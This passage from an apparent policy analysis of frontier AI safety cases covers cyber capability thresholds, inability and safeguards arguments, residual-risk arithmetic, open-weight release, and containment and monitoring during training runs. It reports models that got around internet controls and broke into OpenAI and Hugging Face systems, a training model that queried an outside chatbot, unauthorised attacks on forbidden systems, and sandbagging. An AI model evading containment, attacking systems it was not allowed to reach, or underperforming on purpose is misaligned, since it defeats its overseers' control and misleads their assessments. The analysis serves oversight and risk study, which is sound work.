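Irregular confirmed the large improvement but not the whole basis for the Critical rating. It saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's Critical level refers to "many" hardened systems. The successes against hardened products that OpenAI described in detail involve one browser and one operating system, and OpenAI has withheld the product names because some users may not yet have fixes. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the two companies mean the same thing by "hardened", or whether Astra succeeded for OpenAI because it had more time and computing power.

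Irregular's difficulty grades are also uncertain. Astra solved 39% of the challenges Irregular had predicted would be hard, but only 30% of the medium ones. If experts can't reliably predict which systems a model will find difficult, a threshold that depends on the words "hardened" or "well-defended" will be hard to apply consistently. OpenAI was still right to treat Astra as Critical, because two successful attacks on major products are a serious warning, and waiting for many more would have defeated the purpose of the threshold.

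At launch, OpenAI reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of testers and planned to extend it through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for vetted defenders. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 92% of requests to build an exploit as proof that a flaw was real with Daybreak Blue access, and 2.4% without it. For simulated attacks of the kind security teams use to test their own defences, the figures were 76.9% and 7.4%. The restriction therefore removes most of the dangerous help from ordinary accounts, but it also hinders honest defenders, as OpenAI had acknowledged.

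Outsiders have also questioned how Astra behaves without a malicious user. In an OpenAI test based partly on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack forbidden systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. After the release, AISI ran different simulations and found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be correct, because a model may learn to behave well in one kind of situation and not in another. A developer's own test therefore shouldn't settle the matter, especially if the developer designed it around a failure it already knew about.

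### From a score to an estimate of harm

None of these scores measures how much damage a model would do. OpenAI assessed whether Astra reduces the expertise, time and money needed for three catastrophic scenarios: an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the financial system that costs billions of dollars. The public summary of the assessment gives no probabilities.

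One way to make that link is to model the skill, time and money an attack takes. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework for evaluating cyberattack capabilities divides attacks into stages to find those where a lack of these resources has held attackers back. Its researchers used more than 12,000 recorded cases of attempted AI use in cyberattacks to choose seven typical attack patterns, then looked for tests that matched the most important stages. As with the bottlenecks in weapon acquisition, AI help matters most at the hardest stages, where a large saving can change which targets are worth attacking.

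The following costs are invented.

| Stage | Cost without the model | Cost with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and studying a victim | $2,000 | $500 |
| Getting in | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Taking over the network | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Staying hidden and collecting payment | $3,000 | $2,500 |
| Total | $20,000 | $6,000 |

If one attempt in ten succeeds, the criminal must earn at least $200,000 from each success to break even without the model, but only $60,000 with it. Many smaller companies then become worth attacking, even though the chance of success hasn't changed. The table also suggests testing stealth next, because the last stage's share of the cost has risen from 15% to over 40%, so further progress on getting in would matter less than progress on stealth.

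Analysts can also estimate the yearly damage from cyberattacks. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published nine cyber risk models in 2025 using the method of Murray and colleagues. Each covers one type of attacker and one type of attack. Its inputs are the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of completing each step and the loss from each success. Experts estimate how these inputs would change if attackers had an AI model with a given benchmark score, though some estimates come from AI models used in place of experts. Each risk model then produces a range of likely losses with and without the AI model.

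In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. A simplified model of such attacks might have the following inputs and output. The figures are again invented, and each is a single number, whereas SaferAI would use a range.

| | Without the model | With the model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 260 | × 1.3 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 100 | × 2 |
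| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 4% | 5% | × 1.25 |
| Loss per success | $500,000 | $450,000 | × 0.9 |
| Expected loss per year | $200 million | $585 million | × 2.9 |

The loss per success falls because the criminals now attack smaller companies as well. As in the earlier fraud example, most of the increase in total loss comes from the number of attempts. The higher chance of success alone would have raised the total only to $250 million.

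Converting a benchmark score into these inputs is the weakest part of the method. No data show how many more attacks follow when a model's score rises from 50% to 60%, so experts have to guess. SaferAI's risk models also use Cybench as one of their two measures of capability. Cybench scores can't rise above 100%, so analysts can't use them to distinguish Mythos Preview from the stronger models that follow it. Analysts will have to base their estimates on harder tests, such as ranges with live defenders, and ask the experts again each time models reach the maximum score on a test.

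### What attackers did in autumn 2026

In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. Martin (2026) reported at the time, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

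The attackers used software that security professionals had written to let AI models test defences automatically, together with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's judgement that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more thorough than human ones, but they were easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Some caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold for later use, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026). One of the tools was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October.

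Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026) reported that the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. A month before the warning, NCSC's *Cyber chief* had forecast AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. That forecast was probably too slow for attempted attacks, but it may still prove about right for serious damage, because attackers can target a power company without managing to shut it down.

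Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of recorded software flaws passed 100,000 by mid-November and that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The number of exploited flaws also doubled, to about 1,400 from at most 700 the year before, because the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. That share doesn't measure how many victims each flaw produced. The counts also leave out many of the weaknesses in the NCSC's account, such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections between systems, which are mistakes by individual organisations.

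The observed harm so far resembles the ransomware calculation more than OpenAI's catastrophic scenarios. Attackers have made many more attempts, but with modest skill, as one would expect from NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), which judged that AI was highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks but unlikely to change attackers' goals. No public evidence links a model at the level of Mythos or Astra to a catastrophic attack. Developers restricted those models' strongest functions from the start, however, so the record mostly shows what attackers do with weaker tools. Sceptics can take it as a sign that developers overestimated the danger, but it can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April.

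The autumn attacks expose a gap in safety case triggers at the lower end of the scale. OpenAI's Critical level and Irregular's hardest challenges both concern well-defended targets, but the attackers were using cheap models that anyone could download to find old mistakes in poorly defended ones. A trigger set at the Critical level would have required a safety case for Astra but probably not for those open-weight models. A lower trigger could be based on how many ordinary, imperfectly maintained networks a model can break into for a fixed sum. It would apply to far more models. Attackers can already download several of them, so a safety case could do little about the risk from those releases. It could still affect the next release, particularly if the developer has to compare its predictions with what the NCSC and the FBI have since recorded.

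## What the safety case must show once it is triggered

Wherever a law sets the trigger, it only obliges the developer to make an argument. There are two main kinds. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model can't do the dangerous task well enough to matter, even with no protections. In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model could do the task and claims that protections keep people from misusing the model.

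### The inability argument, step by step

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) develop an inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They chose inability because it is the simplest argument and because developers were mostly relying on it already, often without writing it down. The developer starts with the broad claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then breaks it into narrower claims until a test result can support each one.

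| Step | What the developer does | Example | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk models | Describes an attacker, a method and a target | A technical person without security expertise looks for flaws in critical infrastructure | A model that can't help in these scenarios can't help much with conventional cyberattacks |
| Proxy tasks | Chooses safe tasks that need the same skills, and sets a pass mark | Capture-the-flag puzzles about finding flaws and exploiting them | Anyone who fails these tasks couldn't carry out the attack |
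| Test settings | Decides how the model will attempt the tasks | The model works alone, works with some human guidance, or advises a person | The tests cover the ways an attacker would use the model |
| Results | Runs the tests and asks outsiders to review them | The attacker, with the model's help, still scores below a "cybersecurity apprentice" | The model doesn't raise the attacker to the next level of skill |

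Goemans and colleagues tell developers to start their risk models with the easiest attacks that could still do unacceptable harm. An AI model too weak for those is probably too weak for harder ones, so the risk models don't have to cover every attack. This assumes that people and AI models find the same attacks difficult. Irregular's tests of Astra give some reason to doubt that, since Astra solved more of the challenges experts had expected to be hard than of those they had expected to be medium.

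The pass mark depends on how well people do without the model. Suppose non-experts with a search engine solve 10% of the puzzles and apprentices solve 35%. The claim holds if non-experts with the model solve 20%, but fails if they solve 40%. A developer that tested only the model would not know where to set the pass mark.

The developer also needs to test the model in more than one setting, because a skilled attacker might do better by building it into an automated agent than by asking it questions in a chat window.

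Nobody can write risk models for kinds of attack that don't exist yet. To cover these, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. They acknowledge that harm could happen before the developer responds, and that developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. Even this "inability" argument therefore depends partly on what the company does after release.

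### Where the inability argument breaks

In safety engineering, a "defeater" is a possible reason for a claim to fail. A good safety case lists the defeaters for its claims and explains how the developer has dealt with each.

The most familiar defeater is weak elicitation, in which testers fail to bring out the most the model can do. How hard they need to try depends on the attacker they are representing. Simple prompts may be enough for a beginner. For a skilled group, testers should give the model tools, retrain it on good examples and refine their methods until further work brings little improvement. A state might still get more out of the model, because it may have a private collection of software flaws to train it on. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting thresholds low enough to leave room for such gains. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly treats the result of any single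 round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use.

The proxy tasks may also be unrepresentative. A company that wants to release a model has an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly. Separate puzzles may not measure what a model can do when it combines several skills in one operation. Outside experts can check the choice of tasks, but governments keep some attack methods secret, so a developer may need a national cybersecurity agency to help identify missing tasks.

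Finally, the model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Recent OpenAI models scored lower on the WMDP test when told to underperform, which shows that they are capable of sandbagging but not that they do it without instructions. Goemans and colleagues' 2024 judgement that existing models were very unlikely to have this capability is therefore out of date. Testers can check for sandbagging by retraining a model on correct solutions and seeing whether its score suddenly jumps. A small change is reassuring, but the retraining could have failed to bring out the hidden ability.

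These doubts accumulate because the conclusion needs every claim to be true. Suppose a developer is 90% confident in each of five claims: that it chose the right scenarios, the right tasks and the right pass mark, that it brought out the model's full ability, and that it recorded the results correctly. If the possible errors are independent, it should be only about 59% confident that the whole argument holds. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and they name probabilities as a subject for further work. A regulator should ask for probabilities, because a developer can be confident in each claim and still have much less reason to be confident in the conclusion.

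### Why the argument is unavailable past the threshold

A finding that a model can materially help an attacker contradicts the main claim of an inability argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly says that a developer can argue a model is safe because of its limited capability while it lacks the dangerous ability, but needs explicit protections once the model has it.

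Many models have now passed that point in cybersecurity. Goemans and colleagues suggested taking proxy tasks from Cybench, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview solved every puzzle in that set. A developer that filled in the template for such a model would have to report in the last row that the claim had failed.

A developer can still argue inability in some cases after a trigger. It may dispute the finding, for example by running a large human trial after a quick test gives a worrying score. It may also combine inability with an argument about safeguards. Anthropic could argue that safeguards limit the danger from Mythos 5.1's help with known biological weapons, and that the model isn't yet able to replace the specialists needed for a novel one. But a developer that applied a threshold only because its tests couldn't rule out the capability can't then use those tests to claim inability.

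### The safeguards argument

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* starts with a model that has crossed the threshold. The model's hypothetical developer must show that, with safeguards in place, the model adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm. The attackers considered are novices with less than $30,000 and little relevant experience, and only a project lasting more than two weeks counts as an attempt.

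The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and runs filters on every request and reply. It checks customers' identities, bans accounts that repeatedly make suspicious requests and reports the worst cases to the authorities. It also pays people who report weaknesses, and updates the model and the filters every day.

To measure these protections, the developer goes through four steps:

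1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the help an attacker would need.
2. A red team, made up of people paid to get past the safeguards, tries to obtain useful answers. The developer records how much time each member spends, and grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model).
3. The developer adds time for account bans. Members of the red team keep their accounts during the main test, because real bans would interrupt it, but the developer tells them when they would have lost one. A second team tests how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that figure for illegal methods the team can't use.
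4. Analysts put the total into an uplift model, which estimates how many attackers would persist for that long and how many would succeed.

The calculation starts from the time an attack takes:

Time needed with safeguards = time needed without safeguards + time spent getting past them

The extra time makes some attackers give up, which lowers the average chance of success in the earlier formula for expected added harm. Suppose an attacker needs 60 useful answers and could get them from an unprotected model in 30 days, at two a day. The red team finds that getting past the safeguards adds a day per answer and that bans add another half a day per answer, so the work would take 90 more days, or 120 in total. If 40% of attackers would spend 30 days but only 5% would spend 120, the safeguards cut the number who get all the help they need by seven-eighths.

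The remaining eighth, who are the most patient attackers, still get all of it. An argument based on delay is therefore much stronger for impulsive novices than for organised groups or states, and the paper applies it only to novices. A developer whose trigger concerns a well-resourced team would need a different argument.

The developer can measure the red team's time fairly well if it recruits the right people. The paper asks for a red team that is more skilled than the expected attackers, knows how the safeguards work, earns large rewards for defeating them and owns no shares in the company. How many people will try, and how long they will persist, are much harder to estimate. The only evidence for those figures and several other claims is expert judgement. The paper calls its uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", which is fair. The model is most useful for comparing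 safeguards and finding which assumptions matter.

### The one-month rule

Safeguards can weaken after release, when far more people look for ways past them. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working and promises to correct any dangerous change within a month. If it can't repair the safeguards, it restricts access to the model.

To check whether a one-month response time is short enough, the paper simulates the sudden and complete failure of every safeguard. Risk rises gradually to its new level because attackers still need time to finish their projects. With the paper's example figures, risk takes three months to exceed the limit, so a developer that acts within one month keeps it below the limit.

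This works for slow projects such as making a biological weapon. The paper acknowledges that it has no solution for harms that need only a few requests or a few days. Cyberattacks can be that fast. In OpenAI's tests, Astra built a working attack on a browser in 41 hours. A safety case for cyber capability would need a response time of hours, or safeguards that block dangerous work before any harm occurs.

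### Residual risk when safeguards fail together

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. In its simplest form, a developer can estimate it like this:

Expected added successes = attempts × share that get through × added chance of success for each

Suppose a hypothetical model attracts 1,000 misuse attempts a year. In the first case, the safeguards work as well as they did in red-team testing. In the second, attackers tell each other about a weakness that lets them get past the safeguards in half of all attempts.

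| | Safeguards work as tested | One shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts that get through | 10 | 500 |
| Added chance of success for each | 0.2 percentage points | 0.2 percentage points |
| Expected added successes per year | 0.02 | 1 |

The risk rises from one extra success every 50 years to one every year, although neither the model nor the number of attackers has changed. If each success is a ransomware attack costing $500,000, the expected loss rises from $10,000 to $500,000 a year, which society might tolerate in exchange for a very useful model. If each success kills 10,000 people, even the lower rate means an average of 200 deaths a year. That rate is 200 times the invented tolerance from the worked derivation, a 1 in 10,000 chance a year.

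The two columns differ because safeguard failures are correlated. Once somebody finds a method that works, others can copy it, so a 1% success rate in testing doesn't mean that each later attempt has an independent 1% chance. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* assumes for simplicity that attempts are independent, but acknowledges that some of its assumptions are false and that developers should choose cautious figures to compensate.

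The same problem affects layers of protection. If three filters each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently, only 1 attempt in 1,000 gets past all of them. If they all fail on the same attempts, 100 in 1,000 do. Filters trained on similar examples are likely to miss the same attempts, whereas an identity check and a filter usually fail for different reasons. The developer should therefore test its safeguards together and explain in the safety case why one weakness wouldn't defeat several of them.

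A rare shared weakness can also account for most of the total risk. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one appears and lasts the whole year. The expected number of added successes is then 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.07. More than two-thirds of that comes from the shared weakness, so a developer that reported only the tested figure of 0.02 would understate the risk by a factor of more than three.

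Fast repair lowers this result more than better filters do. If the developer closes the weakness after a month, about 50 attempts get through in the bad year instead of 500, and the overall figure falls from 0.07 to about 0.024. If the developer makes its ordinary filters twice as good but leaves the shared weakness open, the figure falls only to about 0.06. The safety case should therefore include evidence of how quickly the developer notices and repairs a failure, such as timed drills. The estimate assumes that attackers spread their attempts evenly over the year. If they rush to use the weakness before the developer closes it, even a month may be too long.

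### Stolen weights

The example safety case depends on the premise that nobody outside the company is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. A thief with the model's weights could run a private copy without them, and the developer couldn't repair that copy.

A safeguards argument must therefore include a security argument. The developer has to say who might try to steal the weights, what would stop them and how it would discover a theft. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and a rule that more than one person must approve access. These measures are sensible, but listing them isn't evidence that they would stop a particular attacker. The developer could supply that evidence by asking outside specialists to attempt a theft, much as the red team attempts misuse.

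The risk calculation for theft also involves different attackers. Few groups could steal the weights of a leading model, but those that could would probably be states or well-organised criminals, who might gain much more from the model than a novice would. A low expected number of thefts doesn't make the risk small if the thief can publish the weights.

### Open-weight release

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone the access a thief would get by stealing them. In the invented example, all 1,000 attempts could then use the model's full help, and the expected number of added successes would be 2 a year. Refusal training might delay some people, but one skilled user could remove it and share the altered model. Other attackers would then not need to spend the 90 days getting past the safeguards that the earlier time calculation includes for each of them.

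The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on the one-month rule either, because it can't restrict access to copies that people have already downloaded. Goemans and colleagues conclude that a safety case for such a model needs more foresight and more future-proof risk models. A safety case for a hosted model may cover the next few months, but one for an open-weight model has to allow for better tools and training methods for as long as people use the copies.

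A developer can still argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, if testers tried and failed to restore that ability by retraining the model. It can also compare the model with others that are already public, although such comparisons hide the gradual rise in total risk. Or it can argue that society's defences have improved enough to make attacks less likely to succeed or less harmful. This last argument is more plausible in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same model to fix vulnerabilities, than in biology.

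### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which provided a test of the first argument. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company announced the change amid growing fears that autonomous AI would accelerate hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws.

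| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3, which makes it too capable for an inability argument. The result also fits Anthropic's earlier observation that hacking skill comes with general improvement in a model, since Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro nearly matched Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents.

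Leaving material out of training should hold up better than teaching a model to refuse, because the model has less hidden knowledge for a user to unlock. But anyone with the weights can train the model on the missing material. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new version shares its base with K3 and differs mainly in later training. The new version therefore probably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking.

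Moonshot's scores don't show how much work it would take to undo the cuts. A safety case could report how far a skilled team raised the score from 81% by retraining the released model, and how much time, data and computing that took. If the team reached 90% in a weekend with public data, the cuts would give very little protection. If it took months and a large computing budget, the cuts would keep the extra ability from most criminals, though not from a state.

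Moonshot could also point to DeepSeek's model, which was already public and scored 4.7 points higher. That comparison suggests K3.1 Pro added little to what attackers could already get, at least on this test. But K3.1 Pro scored 47.7 points higher than K3. A regulator with a fixed baseline would see both figures and could ask Moonshot to justify the larger one.

Moonshot offered the model through its own apps and API from late October and promised to release the weights by 4 November. For about twelve days, outsiders could test the model while Moonshot could still withhold the weights. A rule for open-weight models could require a longer period of this kind and make the safety case due when it ends.

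### Why the safety case became due earlier

In Moonshot's schedule, publication is the decisive step. A law could also require the safety case before training, or before the company's own staff use the model. If the case is due earlier, the developer has more freedom to change the design but less evidence. Before training there is no model to test, so the developer can argue only from forecasts, earlier models and the security of its training systems.

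Until recently, companies mostly tied their safety requirements to a model's release. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that under OpenAI's 2025 framework, only models rated Critical also needed protections during development. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that OpenAI has released and, only in some cases, internal models.

A safety case due before release would not cover a model that the developer never plans to release. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

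OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident on 5 July, after one of the affected systems became unstable and stopped. OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot", investigated it with the security company CrowdStrike. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published separate reports.

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had also raised concerns with top executives months earlier. The executives told them that tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. If OpenAI had owed a safety case before those tests, somebody would have had to answer the employees' objections in writing.

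When OpenAI slowed development in August, it disclosed that its earlier monitoring had focused on internal use and the largest training runs, which it had considered most dangerous, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It began requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In its 28 September guidelines on safety cases for training runs, OpenAI accepts that these cases can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that developers did not plan.

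The guidelines cover the model's training, the sealed environment it works in and the systems that monitor it. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the developer should do the following:

- **Training:** find and repair exercises that reward cheating, and check whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
- **Containment:** protect the environment in several layers, attack it continually to find weaknesses, and keep records that nobody can alter.
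- **Monitoring:** set a deadline for answering serious alerts, and pause the run automatically if nobody does.

Once the training team has written its argument, another employee looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report that includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the argument, and any one of them can stop the run. The guidelines also call for a plan to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that undermines the argument, such as a new security weakness.

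The dissent report is the best of these ideas. It gives one person the job of finding the defeaters that the training team has an incentive to overlook, and it could work equally well for a safety case about misuse. The veto is also stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's power to recommend, but it belongs to executives whose company loses money whenever a run stops.

### Reviews at each stage

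OpenAI's November document divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | They train and test it in a sealed environment | Containment and monitoring |
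| Internal deployment | Staff use it in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, company messages and source code | The model's own behaviour, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations use it | The model's own behaviour, filters and investigations after the fact |

The safety argument has to change at each stage because the protections change. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust the model's behaviour and relies on keeping it contained. OpenAI calls it a major change in risk when staff start using the model outside the sealed environment. Evidence that the containment works is then no longer enough, and the developer also needs tests of how the model behaves with access to real systems. A public release adds malicious users, so the red-team evidence from the safeguards argument becomes central.

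OpenAI now has a switch that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The switch acts on the systems that run the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't built one into their own program. If the switch fails, the model's output also stops.

A safety case that cites response times should measure the whole period from the first sign of trouble to the moment the model stops, because a fast off switch helps only after someone decides to use it. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI's August rules gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm on the most serious alerts before pausing the work. Either this alert wasn't in that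 category or staff missed the limit.

The right deadline also depends on the capability. A model with strong cyber skills can do damage while it is still in training, so its developer should have to justify the containment before training continues. A model whose main danger is that it could help someone make a biological weapon does little harm until that person can use the model, so the developer can make the misuse argument later, before giving people access. In both cases, the developer should have to make the security argument by the time the weights exist, because someone could steal them from then on.

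All these reviews take place inside the company, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them and OpenAI uses outside testers before it releases its most capable models. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had helped lead its safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly or work with outside experts. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI says that it dismissed the researchers for breaking rules on sensitive information and that safety concerns played no part. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an employee who fears dismissal is unlikely to write a frank dissent report. A law based on OpenAI's process should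 have that report written by someone the developer can't dismiss.

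## Whether the safety case should be mandatory

The leading developers now write safety cases, or documents close to them, because they have chosen to. A law would remove that choice once a model crossed a threshold. The argument for such a law has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm from a weapon or a major cyberattack would fall mostly on people outside the company.
2. The developer holds most of the evidence about its model.
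3. Competition weakens voluntary restraint.
4. Some of the harm would be irreversible, so liability afterwards comes too late.
5. A safety case disciplines a developer's reasoning better than a test report does.
6. Therefore the law should require a safety case when a model reaches the threshold.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) advances the first four premises and reaches the same conclusion. ARI stated the fifth most clearly, after the release of Claude Mythos. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer et al., 2024) adds a standard of proof: regulators should set a maximum risk for each kind of harm, and developers should show that they stay below it. IDAIS participants, meeting in Venice in September 2024, went further on enforcement. They agreed that states could require independent experts to approve the safety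 case for a model above an early-warning threshold before further training or deployment.

### Harm to outsiders

A company that releases a dangerous model earns the revenue, while other people suffer most of the damage. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may cut corners and leave society "to deal with the consequences". Governments regulate factory pollution for the same reason.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, notes that users may capture most of the economic value of frontier AI. A safety case that delays a model's release therefore harms patients, programmers and security teams as well as the developer.

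The delay is worthwhile only if the model is dangerous enough. Suppose a month's delay costs users $1 billion. Righetti estimated the added biological danger at 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he would value at about $100 billion. If writing a safety case had a 1 in 50 chance of leading the developer to halve that danger for a year, the expected benefit would equal the cost. If the danger were a hundredth as large, the delay would not be worth its cost even if the safety case were certain to halve the danger. The first premise therefore supports a duty only for models above a threshold.

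### Evidence in the developer's hands

Bengio and colleagues doubt that governments can quickly build the expertise to evaluate models reliably. They want developers to carry the burden of proof because developers know their own systems best. This is only partly true for nuclear weapons, since governments hold the relevant secrets.

The same knowledge also lets a developer choose which evidence to show, and an understaffed regulator may not notice what is missing. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) provides the best public measure of how much work a review takes. Google DeepMind had published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not do severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Six outsiders each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the argument, which adds up to about four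 months of one person's work.

Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and each model needs one biological and one cyber safety case. If each review took four person-months, the 40 reviews would occupy about 13 full-time staff. Even if a proper review took five times as much work, the regulator would need fewer than 70. A national government can afford that, but would find it harder to recruit specialists whom the developers also want to hire, and to finish each review in less than three months.

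The rule for late reviews matters as much as the size of the regulator's staff. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. A government centre would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but it could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind only as far as the centre's capacity allowed. The offshore rule keeps an installation shut until the review is finished, which gives companies a reason to support a well-funded regulator. It also lets a slow regulator delay useful products.

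Britain's AISI is already a body of experts, but making it the regulator could damage the cooperation with companies that its research depends on. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that AISI could instead advise a separate, independent regulator.

### Competition and foreign models

After Mythos, ARI called Anthropic's restraint responsible but pointed out that little would compel the next developer to do the same. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed that a company can interpret its own ambiguous policy in the way that lets it release a model. The most direct evidence for the third premise is Anthropic's statement in February 2026 that it could not promise to follow its own recommendations if its competitors didn't.

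Making safety cases mandatory can reduce what a developer loses by delaying a release to improve its safeguards. Suppose a one-month delay costs a developer $200 million if its rivals go ahead, because customers switch, but only $20 million if they all wait. Each developer might accept a $20 million loss for better safeguards, but not a $200 million one. A requirement that applied to all of them would keep each one's loss to $20 million.

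A mandate applies only to companies the government can reach. A criminal can still download an open-weight model from abroad, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. ARI accepts that safety cases can't stop capabilities from spreading through published research or unauthorised distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). The IDAIS statement suggests making market access conditional on meeting global standards. That would influence a foreign company that wants customers, but not one that gives its model away.

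Such a law would therefore mainly delay attackers' access to the newest abilities. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the leading ones, as AISI found in mid-2026, the delay from strong safeguards on the leading models would last about that long. It would help more against cyberattacks than against a new disease. The law would do harm if it drove ordinary customers to foreign models with weaker safeguards, but nobody has yet measured how many would switch.

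### Irreversible harm and liability

Liability is meant to prevent accidents as well as compensate for them. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, and its insurer has a reason to ask for proof that it is doing so. Courts can also judge each accident on its facts, so no regulator has to decide in advance which safeguards are good enough.

Liability gives a developer a financial reason to prevent harm only up to the amount it can pay. At Righetti's rate of about $8.3 million per death, an attack that killed 10,000 people would cost about $83 billion. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and insurance, and could spend $1 billion to remove a 3% chance of such an attack. The precaution would save society about $2.5 billion on average but save the company only $600 million, so the company has no financial reason to take it. Insurance doesn't solve this, because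 the insurer's losses are also capped at the policy limit. Victims would also have to prove that the developer's model made a difference, which could be hard if the attacker used several models.

The fourth premise is therefore strong for contagious diseases but weak for ordinary ransomware, where money can repair most of the damage and frequent attacks give insurers data for setting prices. The argument for requiring a safety case for cyber capability has to rest on the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure, or on the first three premises.

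Bengio and colleagues want both safety cases and liability for developers whose safety claims later prove false. Safety cases and liability work well together because a written safety case gives a court a record of what the developer knew and promised.

### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

The most serious challenge to the fifth premise is the loss of a Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force that had a safety case. After fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, the aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board.

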